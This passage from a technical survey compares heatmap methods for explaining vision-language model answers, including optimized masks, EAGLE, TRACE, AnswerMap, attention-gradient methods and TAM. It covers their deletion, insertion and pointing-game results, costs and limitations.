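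The last row shows why the area penalty is necessary. Without it, marking the whole image would be the best choice, with a difference of −2.8 compared with −2.1 for A. With it, adding a second region to A has to improve the difference by more than 1. If no edited image scores above the full image or below the baseline, any addition can improve the difference by at most 0.7, so the mask includes only A. How much of the image a heatmap covers therefore depends on $\lambda_1$ as well as on the model. If the penalty for hiding a region were 0.1 instead of 1, a second region that improved the difference by 0.3 would also appear on the map.

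The actual search uses fractional mask values instead of listing the options like this. It starts from some mask and lowers the values over A, which reduces the total, until the penalties outweigh the gain.

### Choosing the baseline image

The objective depends on the baseline, the image that supplies replacements for hidden pixels. A good baseline contains no evidence for the answer but looks natural enough that the model doesn't react to the edit itself. These aims conflict, because a blank image removes all the evidence but creates a sharp border where it meets the photograph, and borders are strong features for an image network. Blurring avoids the border but may leave some evidence. The Oregon State team found that some earlier work had blurred too lightly, so the classifier could still recognize the object. They therefore check that confidence on the blurred image is close to zero.

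For LVLMs, that check has to be made separately for each question. A heavily blurred photograph of a lawn is still green, so it might support the answer to "What colour is the ground?" but not to "How many people are there?"

Xing and colleagues compared three baselines on LLaVA-1.5. Each cell gives the deletion score and then the insertion score.

| Baseline | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
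| Blurred image | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| Blank image | 0.407 / 0.644 | 0.317 / 0.805 | 0.403 / 0.837 |
| Random noise | 0.381 / 0.696 | 0.295 / 0.838 | 0.392 / 0.884 |

Blurring does better than the other two baselines on insertion, by 0.08 to 0.17. The three baselines are much closer on deletion, and noise is slightly better than blurring on CV-Bench. This makes sense because the insertion test starts from an image that is almost entirely baseline, so an unnatural baseline does the most harm there.

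It is harder to conclude that blurring produces more faithful maps. If the test always restores regions onto a blurred image, it favors maps optimized with blurring. If it instead uses each search's own baseline, the three rows come from three different tests. It would be fairer to test each set of maps with all three baselines.

Researchers haven't settled on a standard for deletion and insertion scores either. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which trains a vision-language model with a reward based on its heatmaps, restores pixels onto a blank canvas and reports the score at 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. Its scores aren't comparable with those of Xing and colleagues, even though both use the same names.

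### Comparison with other methods

Xing and colleagues compared their method with Grad-CAM, T-MM and IIA. T-MM (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) passes gradient-weighted attention through the layers of a transformer. IIA comes from *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, 2023) and was designed for convolutional networks and vision transformers. The test data were the filtered questions from the three benchmarks plus LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images. Each cell again gives deletion then insertion, and a dash marks a method that can't run on Cambrian.

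| Model and test data | Grad-CAM | T-MM | IIA | Optimized mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, MMVP | 0.679 / 0.441 | 0.778 / 0.418 | 0.401 / 0.805 | 0.366 / 0.811 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MMStar | 0.689 / 0.372 | 0.869 / 0.283 | 0.333 / 0.870 | 0.292 / 0.953 |
| LLaVA-1.5, CV-Bench | 0.651 / 0.587 | 0.869 / 0.461 | 0.457 / 0.884 | 0.402 / 0.965 |
| LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Bench | 0.685 / 0.379 | 0.808 / 0.378 | 0.371 / 0.824 | 0.358 / 0.864 |
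| LLaVA-OneVision, MMVP | 0.341 / 0.501 | 0.528 / 0.589 | 0.576 / 0.551 | 0.305 / 0.778 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, MMStar | 0.406 / 0.550 | 0.575 / 0.620 | 0.621 / 0.578 | 0.317 / 0.870 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, CV-Bench | 0.443 / 0.562 | 0.594 / 0.630 | 0.660 / 0.553 | 0.295 / 0.924 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVA-Bench | 0.334 / 0.549 | 0.589 / 0.655 | 0.541 / 0.612 | 0.301 / 0.803 |
| Cambrian, MMVP | 0.416 / 0.513 | – | – | 0.375 / 0.657 |
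| Cambrian, MMStar | 0.391 / 0.656 | – | – | 0.334 / 0.860 |
| Cambrian, CV-Bench | 0.471 / 0.599 | – | – | 0.340 / 0.849 |
| Cambrian, LLaVA-Bench | 0.452 / 0.582 | – | – | 0.372 / 0.786 |

The optimized masks have the best score in every comparison. Their margin over IIA is sometimes tiny on LLaVA-1.5, such as 0.006 for insertion on MMVP, but it is large on LLaVA-OneVision.

The table doesn't include a random heatmap, but one would get the same score on deletion and insertion, on average, if both tests use the same baseline. This is because removing a random 30% of an image leaves as much visible as restoring a random 70%. A useful map should have an insertion score well above its deletion score.

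By this standard, Grad-CAM and T-MM do worse than chance on LLaVA-1.5 on all four datasets, and IIA does worse than chance on LLaVA-OneVision on three of the four. Beating those maps is therefore only weak evidence for the optimized masks. The size of the optimized masks' gap is stronger evidence, ranging from 0.28 for Cambrian on MMVP to 0.66 for LLaVA-1.5 on MMStar.

Chen and colleagues ran the method themselves and got a much weaker result. On MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, the method's insertion score was 0.772 and its deletion score 0.770. LLaVA-CAM, a gradient method that adapts a Grad-CAM variant to token probabilities, scored 0.776 and 0.775. By the standard above, both methods are close to random.

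Some of this is due to the scoring. Chen and colleagues average probabilities over all the tokens in the answer, including the many that hardly respond to the image, which brings the two scores closer together. But when they counted only tokens that clearly changed without the image, the scores for the optimized masks were still 0.583 and 0.578. Their own method, EAGLE, reached 0.687 and 0.503 on the same tokens, so the test can separate good maps from bad ones.

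The optimized masks did better on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, scoring 0.451 for insertion and 0.385 for deletion on the image-dependent tokens from MMVP, a gap of 0.065. The gap was 0.013 for LLaVA-CAM and 0.223 for EAGLE. Chen and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and a parameter-sensitive method may do badly with settings its developers wouldn't have chosen. Still, the large gaps that Xing and colleagues report evidently don't occur in every setup.

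Chen and colleagues also used the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a word's heatmap falls inside a box people have drawn around the object. For object words in LLaVA-1.5's captions, the optimized masks passed 66% of the time, compared with 25% for LLaVA-CAM and 81% for EAGLE. This result is independent of the optimized score, but it measures plausibility. The Oregon State team had earlier relied on a heatmap method that did well in the pointing game but turned out to be unreliable. Such maps can follow strong edges, and objects tend to have strong edges whether or not the classifier uses them.

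In the MMVP runs on LLaVA-1.5, optimizing the masks took 34.8 seconds and 92.9 GB of graphics memory per explanation. LLaVA-CAM took 12.2 seconds and 34.4 GB, while EAGLE used only 15.4 GB but took 252.6 seconds.

### Grading a method on what it optimizes

The objective rewards a low score when the marked regions are hidden and a high score when only they are visible. The deletion and insertion tests measure nearly the same things. Grad-CAM, T-MM and IIA don't search for maps that do well on these tests, so the comparison favours the optimized masks. EAGLE has the same advantage because its search also combines sufficiency and necessity.

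Qi and colleagues regard this as a strength. They argue that if a heatmap is meant to mark regions whose removal changes the output, it is natural to optimize for that directly. The argument has some merit, because a map that does badly on deletion and insertion has failed to find the regions that matter most under those edits, however it was made. The search and the test are also not identical, since the search adjusts one soft mask, while the test turns the finished map into a ranking and measures a series of edited images.

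A search can raise a score in ways unrelated to how the model processes the original image. Adversarial masks are a known example. I-GOS optimized deletion and got good deletion scores from masks that failed on insertion. Adding insertion to the objective fixed that failure, but it meant insertion was no longer an independent test. The smoothness penalty and the blurred baseline make similar failures less likely, but deletion and insertion scores can't show whether any remain.

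Evidence from outside the objective is therefore more persuasive than another good score. After iGOS++ highlighted the printed characters for the chest X-ray classifier, removing them from the data significantly improved how well classifiers generalized. This improvement supports the map independently of its score. Xing and colleagues offer no comparable result for an LVLM.

*AnswerMap* (2026), which builds heatmaps from a model's own answers, uses a test that would also suit optimized masks. It starts from a correct answer, deletes the region the map marks, and asks the question again. It then compares how often the answer changes with how often it changes when a random region of equal size is deleted. The mask search doesn't directly optimize for a change in the written answer, and the random region shows how much damage any deletion of that size would do. In a separate test, *AnswerMap*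 asks the model to point to the object in question and checks whether the point falls where the map is high. Another easy check would be to optimize the mask using blur to hide parts of the image, then test it using noise instead. The mask should keep most of its advantage over a random region if it marks what the model relies on rather than exploiting a quirk of blurred pixels.

### When the answer barely depends on the image

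Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not work when the real image and the baseline give similar scores. In the four-region example, suppose the baseline scores −0.4 instead of −3.0, while the full image still scores −0.2. Marking nothing gives a difference of 0.2, and marking everything gives −0.2. Marking a region can therefore lower the difference by at most 0.4 but adds a penalty of 1, so the best mask marks nothing and the heatmap is blank.

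The map should be blank, but a user might not see it that way. A search that stops after a few steps leaves small irregularities in the mask, and software that fits the colour scale to each map would show them in bright red, so it is worth checking the difference between the two scores before looking at any heatmap.

XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)* reports a related limit for classifiers, which is that the method doesn't work well when the model's confidence is very low or its prediction is wrong. It explains that a score that starts low has little room to fall along the path between the image and the baseline, and that the gradients then contain little information.

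For LVLMs, low confidence is probably a bigger concern than wrong answers. The search can work whenever an answer has a high probability with the image and a low one without it. That can be true of a wrong answer, such as when LLaVA-OneVision calls a flower yellow because its centre is yellow. But when the probability is spread over several answers, the chosen word has a low probability even with the whole image, so restoring the image can't raise it far.

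## Testing parts of the image without access to the model's weights

Optimizing a mask requires gradients, and only someone who has the model's weights can compute them. Companies usually offer their strongest models only through an API, an interface that accepts an image and a question and returns text, sometimes with token probabilities. Black-box methods can work through such an interface. A researcher feeds in altered copies of the image and infers from changes in the probabilities which regions matter. The oldest of these methods is occlusion, which hides one region at a time, as Zeiler and Fergus did with a grey square.

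### Why hiding one region can show nothing

Suppose a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a photograph of two dogs contains a dog. In this made-up example, the probability of "Yes" is 0.98 for the full image and 0.03 for the baseline image.

| Region | Probability of "Yes" with the region hidden | Probability of "Yes" with only the region shown |
|---|---|---|
| Left dog | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Right dog | 0.97 | 0.94 |
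| Background | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Hiding any one region lowers the probability by 0.01, so occlusion gives each dog the same score as the background. As in the photograph of several seals, the rest of the image still supports the answer. The dogs score higher than the background only when the model is given each region alone.

Showing regions alone has a different weakness. If a shop sign is split across two regions, the model may not be able to read the name from either one alone. EAGLE, which Chen and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, therefore combines the two kinds of test. *AnswerMap* shows parts of the image alone and makes far fewer calls to the model.

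### EAGLE: adding regions one at a time

EAGLE first divides the image into superpixels, which are small regions whose borders tend to follow edges in the picture. Chen and colleagues tested 36, 50 and 64 regions per image. The user then picks the tokens to explain, which can be one word or the whole answer. For a set of regions $S$ out of all regions $U$, the score is

$$F(S) = \sum_{t\in T} p_t(S) + \sum_{t\in T}\big(1 - p_t(U\setminus S)\big)$$

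where $T$ is the set of chosen tokens and $p_t(S)$ is the probability of token $t$ when only $S$ is visible and the earlier words of the answer stay fixed. The first sum measures sufficiency and the second measures necessity.

The search is greedy. At each step it adds the region that raises $F$ most, and it never removes one. In the two-dog photograph, the left dog alone scores 0.95 + (1 − 0.97) = 0.98, the right dog 0.97 and the background about 0.07, so the left dog comes first. If showing both dogs without the background gives a probability of 0.97, adding the right dog raises $F$ to 0.97 + (1 − 0.04) = 1.93. Adding the background instead would raise it only to 1.03. The order is left dog, right dog, background, which is what a user would want.

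The heatmap is less satisfactory. It gives the first region a score of 0, and each later region the previous region's score minus the size of the change in $F$:

$$A_1 = 0, \qquad A_i = A_{i-1} - \big|F(\pi_{:i}) - F(\pi_{:i-1})\big|$$

where $\pi_{:i}$ is the set of the first $i$ regions. The left dog gets 0, the right dog −0.95 and the background −0.97. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these become 1, 0.02 and 0, so the right dog looks like background. The formula subtracts a region's gain from that region's own score, which means that a very useful second region ends up far below the first. With 64 regions, each dog would cover several of them and the drop would be more gradual, but the formula would still push useful late additions down. The ranking doesn't have this problem, and it is all that the insertion and deletion tests need. For images with redundant evidence, the order is probably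 a better guide than the colours.

Greedy search is also guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score if $F$ has diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less when more regions are already visible. For LVLMs this holds only approximately, so the guarantee weakens to $1-e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how close $F$ comes to having diminishing returns. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the guarantee is 39%. The property fails for the split shop sign, because the second half adds more once the first is visible.

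### Measuring reliance on the language prior

EAGLE also scores how far each token depended on the image, by summing how far its probability at each step of the search lies above the lowest value:

$$I_t = \sum_{r}\Big(p_t(\pi_{:r}) - \min_j p_t(\pi_{:j})\Big)$$

A token whose probability stays at 0.95 throughout scores 0, which suggests that the model wrote it from its language prior. In a hypothetical four-step search, a token with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 2.4, while one with 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.8.

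The algorithm listing in Chen and colleagues' supplement has a different formula, which sums how far each value lies below the highest one. It gives the first token 0.8 and the second 2.4, reversing their order. Both formulas give 0 to a token that ignores the image, but they can rank image-dependent tokens differently, so comparing published scores requires knowing which formula produced them.

### How well EAGLE's maps perform

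The clearest results are for single object words in captions of photographs from MS COCO, a large collection with labelled objects. The TAM method uses the model's internal activations.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, insertion / deletion | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, pointing game | InternVL3.5 4B, insertion / deletion | InternVL3.5 4B, pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.417 / 0.477 | 22% | 0.499 / 0.504 | 32% |
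| Optimized mask | 0.482 / 0.348 | 67% | 0.519 / 0.398 | 58% |
| TAM | 0.577 / 0.317 | 54% | 0.632 / 0.352 | 58% |
| EAGLE | 0.811 / 0.213 | 78% | 0.862 / 0.171 | 81% |

EAGLE's lead over other methods is smaller for full answers to questions than for captions. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, its insertion score beats the best alternative by 0.14 for whole captions but by only 0.03 for answers on MMVP. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to how much of an answer comes from reasoning and the language prior.

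In an ablation on captions, sufficiency alone gives an insertion score of 0.698 and a deletion score of 0.525, while necessity alone gives 0.618 and 0.461. Combining them gives 0.701 and 0.460, so sufficiency contributes almost entirely to insertion and necessity almost entirely to deletion. Using 64 regions instead of 36 improves insertion by only 0.014 and leaves deletion about the same, but it roughly triples the number of sets to test.

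Chen and colleagues also applied EAGLE to hallucinations. They took the questions each model had answered wrongly in RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE benchmark, and computed the map for the correct answer, "Yes" or "No". They then removed the regions they held responsible for the error until the model's written answer became correct. On LLaVA-1.5, this required removing 8.4% of the image on average, compared with 47.7% for optimized masks. Across four models, removing at most a tenth of the image corrected between 74% and 80% of the errors, while no other method corrected more than 42%.

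Some of the cases are convincing. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard in a picture that contained a surfboard, and the map marked the surfboard. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork until the researchers removed the head of the fork. The percentages are harder to interpret, because the search is given the correct answer and tries thousands of edits to favour it. An edit can flip a yes/no answer without removing the cause of the mistake. The procedure also can't detect that an answer is wrong.

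### Starting the search from a better set

With 64 regions, the greedy search considers 64 sets at the first step, 63 at the second and so on, for a total of 2,080. Each set requires two altered images, so the full search takes about 4,160 forward passes. On their project page, Chen and colleagues show EAGLE applied to GPT-5.2 through its API, and report that stopping early and using a sliding window make the search about 20 times faster.

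*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) describes another way to reduce computation. In object detection, its search kept over 95% of the greedy search's quality with about 20% of the computation. The reduction is smaller for LVLMs. When Gu and colleagues ran it on POPE, it needed 54% of the greedy search's forward passes on Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 36% on LLaVA-1.5, while insertion scores fell by less than 0.01.

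Gu and colleagues' own work, from July 2026, is about where to start a greedy search, which can begin badly when evidence is spread over regions that are useful only together. One of their methods, CoPAIR, merges neighbouring regions into larger groups, tests the groups and the most promising pairs, and starts the search from the best candidate. The other, TRACE, searches directly for a good set of exactly $k$ regions. It scores many random sets of that size, then makes the regions that appear often in the best sets more likely to be drawn in the next round. After several rounds it returns the best set it has found, which can serve as a heatmap on its own or as the start of a full ranking.

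Using TRACE as the starting point for the greedy search helps only a little. On POPE, it raised the insertion score from 0.931 to 0.935 on Qwen2.5-VL 3B and from 0.915 to 0.917 on LLaVA-1.5, while using about 4% fewer forward passes. On RePOPE, the insertion score rose from 0.768 to 0.786 on LLaVA-1.5 but fell by 0.001 on Qwen. The ordinary greedy search evidently had little room for improvement on these yes/no questions.

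TRACE is more useful when the goal is to find a single small region. On RePOPE, one TRACE mask produced the correct answer in 255 of 270 cases for Qwen (94.44%) and 288 of 300 for LLaVA-1.5 (96.00%). Optimized masks did so in 72.59% and 70.33% of cases, even though that method could try a series of mask sizes. The caution about EAGLE's repairs applies here too, since TRACE scores its candidates by how well they support the correct answer. If the correct answer is "No", a few regions without the misleading object may be enough to produce it. TRACE also requires choosing $k$ in advance, and its results vary slightly between runs because it samples randomly.

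In the same experiments, optimized masks used 93.9 GB of memory on LLaVA-1.5 as originally run, but a more memory-efficient implementation by Gu and colleagues needed only 18.9 GB. TRACE used 13.4 GB and took about as long, at 22 seconds per sample. The strongest practical argument for black-box search is therefore that it doesn't need the model's weights.

### AnswerMap: rows and columns

*AnswerMap*, from September 2026, makes a map with 16 calls to the model instead of thousands. It cuts the image into $K$ horizontal bands and, separately, $K$ vertical bands. The model sees each band alone, together with a question about whether the thing the user asked about is present in it, to be answered "Yes" or "No". The method doesn't use the written reply. It takes the model's raw scores for the two words, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and turns them into a probability:

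$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the scores are 3.2 and 1.0, for example, the probability of "Yes" is 0.90. The value for the cell where row $i$ crosses column $j$ is the product of the two band probabilities:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Filling a whole grid with such products is called an outer product. For an image with one dog in the top left corner and a 2 by 2 grid, the result might look like this:

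| | Left column, $p = 0.8$ | Right column, $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top row, $p = 0.9$ | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Bottom row, $p = 0.2$ | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The method also locates two dogs side by side in the top row, both of which occlusion would have missed. Each column contains a dog, so if both columns get a probability of 0.9, the top row 0.9 and the bottom row 0.1, each top cell scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and each bottom cell 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

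The idea comes from video. *GridProbe* (Eltahir, Ayash and colleagues, 2026) arranges 144 frames in a 12 by 12 grid and shows a model each row and each column, which takes 24 calls. It then scores each frame by multiplying the model's confidence in its preferred answer for that frame's row by its confidence in its preferred answer for that frame's column, and uses the scores to choose the relevant frames.

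An 8 by 8 image grid takes 16 model calls, compared with 65 for occlusion. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, this reduces the time per map from 1.80 seconds to 0.41. Making the grid finer eventually stops improving the map, because a very thin strip shows too little for the model to recognize anything. *AnswerMap* gets better results by multiplying the maps from a 3 by 3 and a 5 by 5 grid, which also takes 16 calls. The two grids have boundaries in different places, so together they divide the image more finely than either alone.

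### AnswerMap's two tests

The figures below are for Qwen3-VL 4B. The pointing test measures how well the map agrees with the model's own pointing on 800 descriptions from RefCOCOg. The score is an AUC, here the probability that the map ranks the cell the model points to above a random cell, so chance is 0.5. In the deletion test, the researchers cover the 8 highest-scoring of the map's 64 cells with grey and count how many correct answers change. This test uses 400 questions from TextVQA, which is about text in photographs, and 800 from GQA, which is about objects and their relations.

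| Method | Agreement with pointing (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 grids | 0.853 | 52.3% | – |
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 grid | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| T-MM | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

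The contrast between 0.85 and 0.38 on the pointing test overstates the case against attention. *AnswerMap* attributes the low score to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever the question. But the last layer scores 0.464 on the same data, so the "best" layer isn't the best by this measure. On the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, attention reaches 0.634, against 0.823 for the 8 by 8 map. The test also favors *AnswerMap*, because both the map and the point come from asking the model where something is. Agreement between them shows that the model locates things consistently, but it is weak evidence about what produced a particular answer.

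The deletion test is closer to that question, and occlusion nearly matches *AnswerMap* on it. *AnswerMap*'s lead of 4.6 points on TextVQA is at most 18 answers. On the three other models, the lead is below one point: 51.1% against 50.3% on Qwen3-VL 8B, 45.8% against 45.0% on the 30-billion-parameter version, and 50.4% against 50.0% on InternVL3.5 8B. With at most 400 questions, those gaps could easily be chance.

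This is a little surprising if redundancy is a serious problem for occlusion. One likely reason is that the word a TextVQA question asks about often appears only once in the picture, so there is little redundancy to overcome. Questions about images with repeated objects would be a better test, provided the deletion covered every copy. So far, the best-supported advantage of *AnswerMap* over occlusion is that it gets similar deletion results with a quarter of the calls.

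A changed answer in the deletion test doesn't prove that the original answer came from the covered region, because covering part of an image can evidently change an answer that the model would give with no image. For some TextVQA questions, the model gave the same answer when the researchers removed the whole image, so it apparently didn't need the image. Yet covering the map's region changed 22.0% of those answers, while covering a random region changed 2.4%.

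### Using the map to catch and correct errors

The highest value in the map can help detect hallucinated objects. On POPE, Qwen3-VL 4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, and in 223 of those cases the object wasn't there. The highest value separated the true claims from the false ones with an AUC of 0.833. This is more useful for checking an answer than EAGLE's repairs, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

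Using the map to improve answers works less well. On 500 TextVQA questions, giving the model a close-up of the map's region as a second image corrected half of its 42 wrong answers, but a random close-up corrected 38% of them. The map's close-up also made some correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%, a net gain of four answers.

### False peaks and the missing answer

Multiplying rows by columns loses information about which row goes with which column. If one dog is in the top left corner of a 2×2 grid and another is in the bottom right, every row and every column contains a dog. If all four probabilities are 0.9, every cell gets 0.81, including the two empty ones. Moving the dogs to the other two corners would produce the same map. On a finer grid, two dogs placed diagonally produce four peaks, two of them false. Combining several grids doesn't solve this, because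 each grid has the same ambiguity. Showing the model each peak on its own should usually reveal which ones are real, but this takes one extra call per peak.

*AnswerMap* also ran on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol through its API, which supplied the probabilities of the first token. For "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", the 8 by 8 grid marked both trucks in the picture. Combining several grids, using 58 calls, narrowed the map to the correct truck. A few such examples show that the method works on a closed model, but the two tests used only open models.

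A more basic limit is that the map is computed without the model's written answer, because each band question contains only the user's query. Suppose a user asks what breed a dog is and the model replies "husky", mainly because the picture contains snow. The map would probably mark the dog, since the question asks about it, and would be the same if the model had replied "poodle". *AnswerMap* describes reliance on the image as "guaranteed by construction", but the guarantee covers only locations computed from the map, not the model's written answers. Its own results are consistent with this, since the map's maximum doesn't predict whether a TextVQA answer needed the image (AUC 0.49).

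EAGLE avoids this problem by scoring the tokens the model wrote. For "husky", it would test which regions raise the probability of that word, and the snow could score highest. One could combine the two approaches by showing the model each band alone and reading the probability of the written answer. That would keep the number of calls low, but a thin band might not contain both the dog and enough snow to make "husky" likely.

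## Reading attention, gradients and activations inside the model

Black-box tests need many runs because each run shows only how one edit changes the output. A researcher who has the model's weights can instead record what happens inside the model as it generates an answer and turn it into a heatmap, often in under a second. But a strong internal signal doesn't show that the output depended on it, so researchers still have to test these heatmaps by editing the image.

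### Raw attention and attention sinks

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads that work in parallel. LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 heads across its layers. When the model writes a token, each head assigns a weight to every token so far, and the weights add up to 1. The head multiplies a vector computed from each token by that token's weight and adds up the results. Laying the weights of the visual tokens over the image gives a raw attention map.

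A vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output, even if its attention weight is large. The weights must also add up to 1, even when no token has useful information for a head. In trained models, the spare weight tends to fall on the same few attention sinks, whatever the question. Sinks in the image are often on plain background such as sky or a wall, which is usually near the border of a photograph. Raw attention maps can therefore be brightest near the edges and look much the same for different prompts.

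Choosing better heads could help, but it is difficult. A published method tests heads on a set of calibration examples to find those that locate objects. *AnswerMap* tried a version that chose heads separately for each image, without calibration. Covering the regions it marked did no more damage than covering random ones.

### T-MM: attention times gradient

T-MM multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which is how fast the score of the written word would rise if that weight rose slightly. The score here is the logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head has these values as the model writes "dog":

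| Token | Attention | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky patch | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Dog patch | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Last text token | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Raw attention ranks the sky twice as high as the dog. The product ranks the dog ten times as high as the sky.

T-MM sets negative products to zero and averages the rest over the heads of layer $\ell$, which gives a matrix $\bar A_\ell$. It then updates a relevance matrix $R$:

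$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A_\ell R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix, so each token is at first relevant only to itself. With a single head, the last text token's row in the example starts as (0, 0, 1) and becomes (0.06, 0.60, 1.05) after this layer. In later layers, if the last token draws on another text token that has already collected information from the dog patch, multiplying by $R$ passes part of that relevance to the last token. The heatmap consists of the values for the visual tokens in the last text token's row after the final layer.

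This sum weights every layer equally, which becomes a problem in deep models. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) found that T-MM worked badly on Qwen2.5-VL 32B with all the layers and much better with only the last 12.

### GLIMPSE: weighting heads, layers and words

GLIMPSE starts from the same product of attention and positive gradient but adds weights at three points, the first of which is the heads. For each head, Shen divides the sum of the positive products by the sum of the positive gradients. This gives the head's average attention where more attention would raise the word's score. In the dog example this is 0.71 / 2.6 = 0.27. A head that gave the dog patch 0.8 of its attention and split the rest equally would get 0.64. A softmax turns these values into weights that add up to 1.

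The second set is for layers. Each layer's weight combines the total size of its gradients, $g_\ell$, with a prior that favours later layers:

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{g_\ell s_\ell}{\sum_k g_k s_k}, \qquad s_\ell \propto e^{\lambda_d \ell}$$

Shen's best setting is $\lambda_d = 0.2$. At this setting, the prior alone gives the last 12 layers of a 64-layer model 91% of the weight. GLIMPSE uses every layer, but the early layers hardly affect the map unless their gradients are very large.

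The third set is for the words of the answer. GLIMPSE makes a map $R_t$ for each token $t$ and adds the maps together:

$$\text{map} = \sum_t \beta_t R_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t a_t}{\sum_k p_k a_k}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave the token and $a_t$ is the token's average relevance to the words of the prompt. This differs from the log-likelihood ratio, which selects words that the image made more likely. In "The ears of the dog are erect", suppose "ears" has a probability of 0.95 and a prompt relevance of 0.4, and "erect" has 0.90 and 0.2. "Ears" then gets about twice the weight, although the question supplied that word and the image supplied only "erect". The individual maps partly compensate for this, because a word that draws little from the image has low values throughout its map.

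Shen tested the maps by removing or restoring up to 30% of the image patches. The scores use the log-likelihood of the model's own answer, rescaled like Xing and colleagues' scores. Each cell gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better).

| Method | 5% of patches | 15% of patches | 30% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.904 / 0.081 | 0.813 / 0.115 | 0.723 / 0.249 |
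| Attention Rollout | 0.975 / −0.089 | 0.945 / 0.032 | 0.901 / 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 / 0.027 | 0.872 / 0.124 | 0.782 / 0.251 |
| T-MM, all layers | 0.979 / 0.078 | 0.943 / 0.120 | 0.896 / 0.194 |
| T-MM, last 12 layers | 0.937 / −0.005 | 0.802 / 0.170 | 0.719 / 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 / 0.134 | 0.718 / 0.276 | 0.617 / 0.424 |
| Maps made by people | 0.852 / 0.149 | 0.707 / 0.344 | 0.589 / 0.502 |

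Attention Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers without using gradients. The comparison has no random map, but as a rough reference, the 30% scores would be 0.85 for deletion and 0.15 for insertion if confidence were proportional to the visible area. Rollout scores worse than this on both, and T-MM with all layers scores worse on deletion. GLIMPSE is clearly better than the other automatic methods, but maps made by people with no information about the model beat it on all six scores. GLIMPSE therefore misses some of the regions on which the answers depend most.

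Shen's ablation instead measures agreement with maps made by people. The score is the heatmap's average value at the places people marked most strongly, in standard deviations above the map's mean. The full method scores 1.014. Replacing the head weights with a simple average lowers this to 0.950, and removing the confidence weights lowers it to 0.798. Removing the depth prior lowers it to −0.210, which puts the places people marked below the map's average. This fits the T-MM result, since in both cases early layers outweigh later ones. Because the score measures plausibility, the ablation can't establish that the prior makes the map more faithful. Shen also uses these scores to dispute Xing and colleagues' finding that models and people look at different regions.

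GLIMPSE needs one backward pass per generated token. Shen suggests that adding an instruction to find the important regions before answering can give more concentrated maps, but the map then explains an answer to the modified prompt rather than the original.

### TAM: matching image patches to words

TAM (Token Activation Map), which Li and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, uses the vectors of the visual tokens instead of attention. To choose the next word, a language model multiplies the last token's final vector by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row per vocabulary entry. The logit lens applies the same matrix to other vectors. For a visual token with vector $z_i$ and the vocabulary entry $k$, it gives

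$$a_i(k) = [W_U z_i]_k$$

A high value means that the patch's vector matches the word, and the values for all patches form a raw map.

These raw maps overlap. In an example from Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, a caption mentions a horse and then its rider, and the map for "rider" spreads onto the horse. TAM combines the maps of earlier words into an interference map $\hat A_t$, giving more weight to words that are textually related to the current one. It then subtracts as much of $\hat A_t$ as best fits the raw map $A_t$ and sets negative values to zero:

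$$\tilde A_t = \max(0,\, A_t - \beta \hat A_t), \qquad \beta = \arg\min_\beta \lVert A_t - \beta \hat A_t\rVert^2$$

Suppose the rider, horse and sky patches score 6, 4 and 1 on the raw map for "rider", and 1, 4 and 0 on the interference map. The best $\beta$ is 22/17 ≈ 1.29, which gives scores of 4.7, 0 and 1. A filter then removes isolated bright patches.

Fanelli and colleagues attribute the overlap to information that the model carries forward from earlier words. That can't fully explain the overlap in models such as LLaVA, in which the image comes before the question. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEX-AR* that the visual tokens' vectors don't change as the answer grows, because each token can draw only on tokens before it. Some of the overlap must come from patches that contain information about their neighbours, or from words whose rows in $W_U$ are similar.

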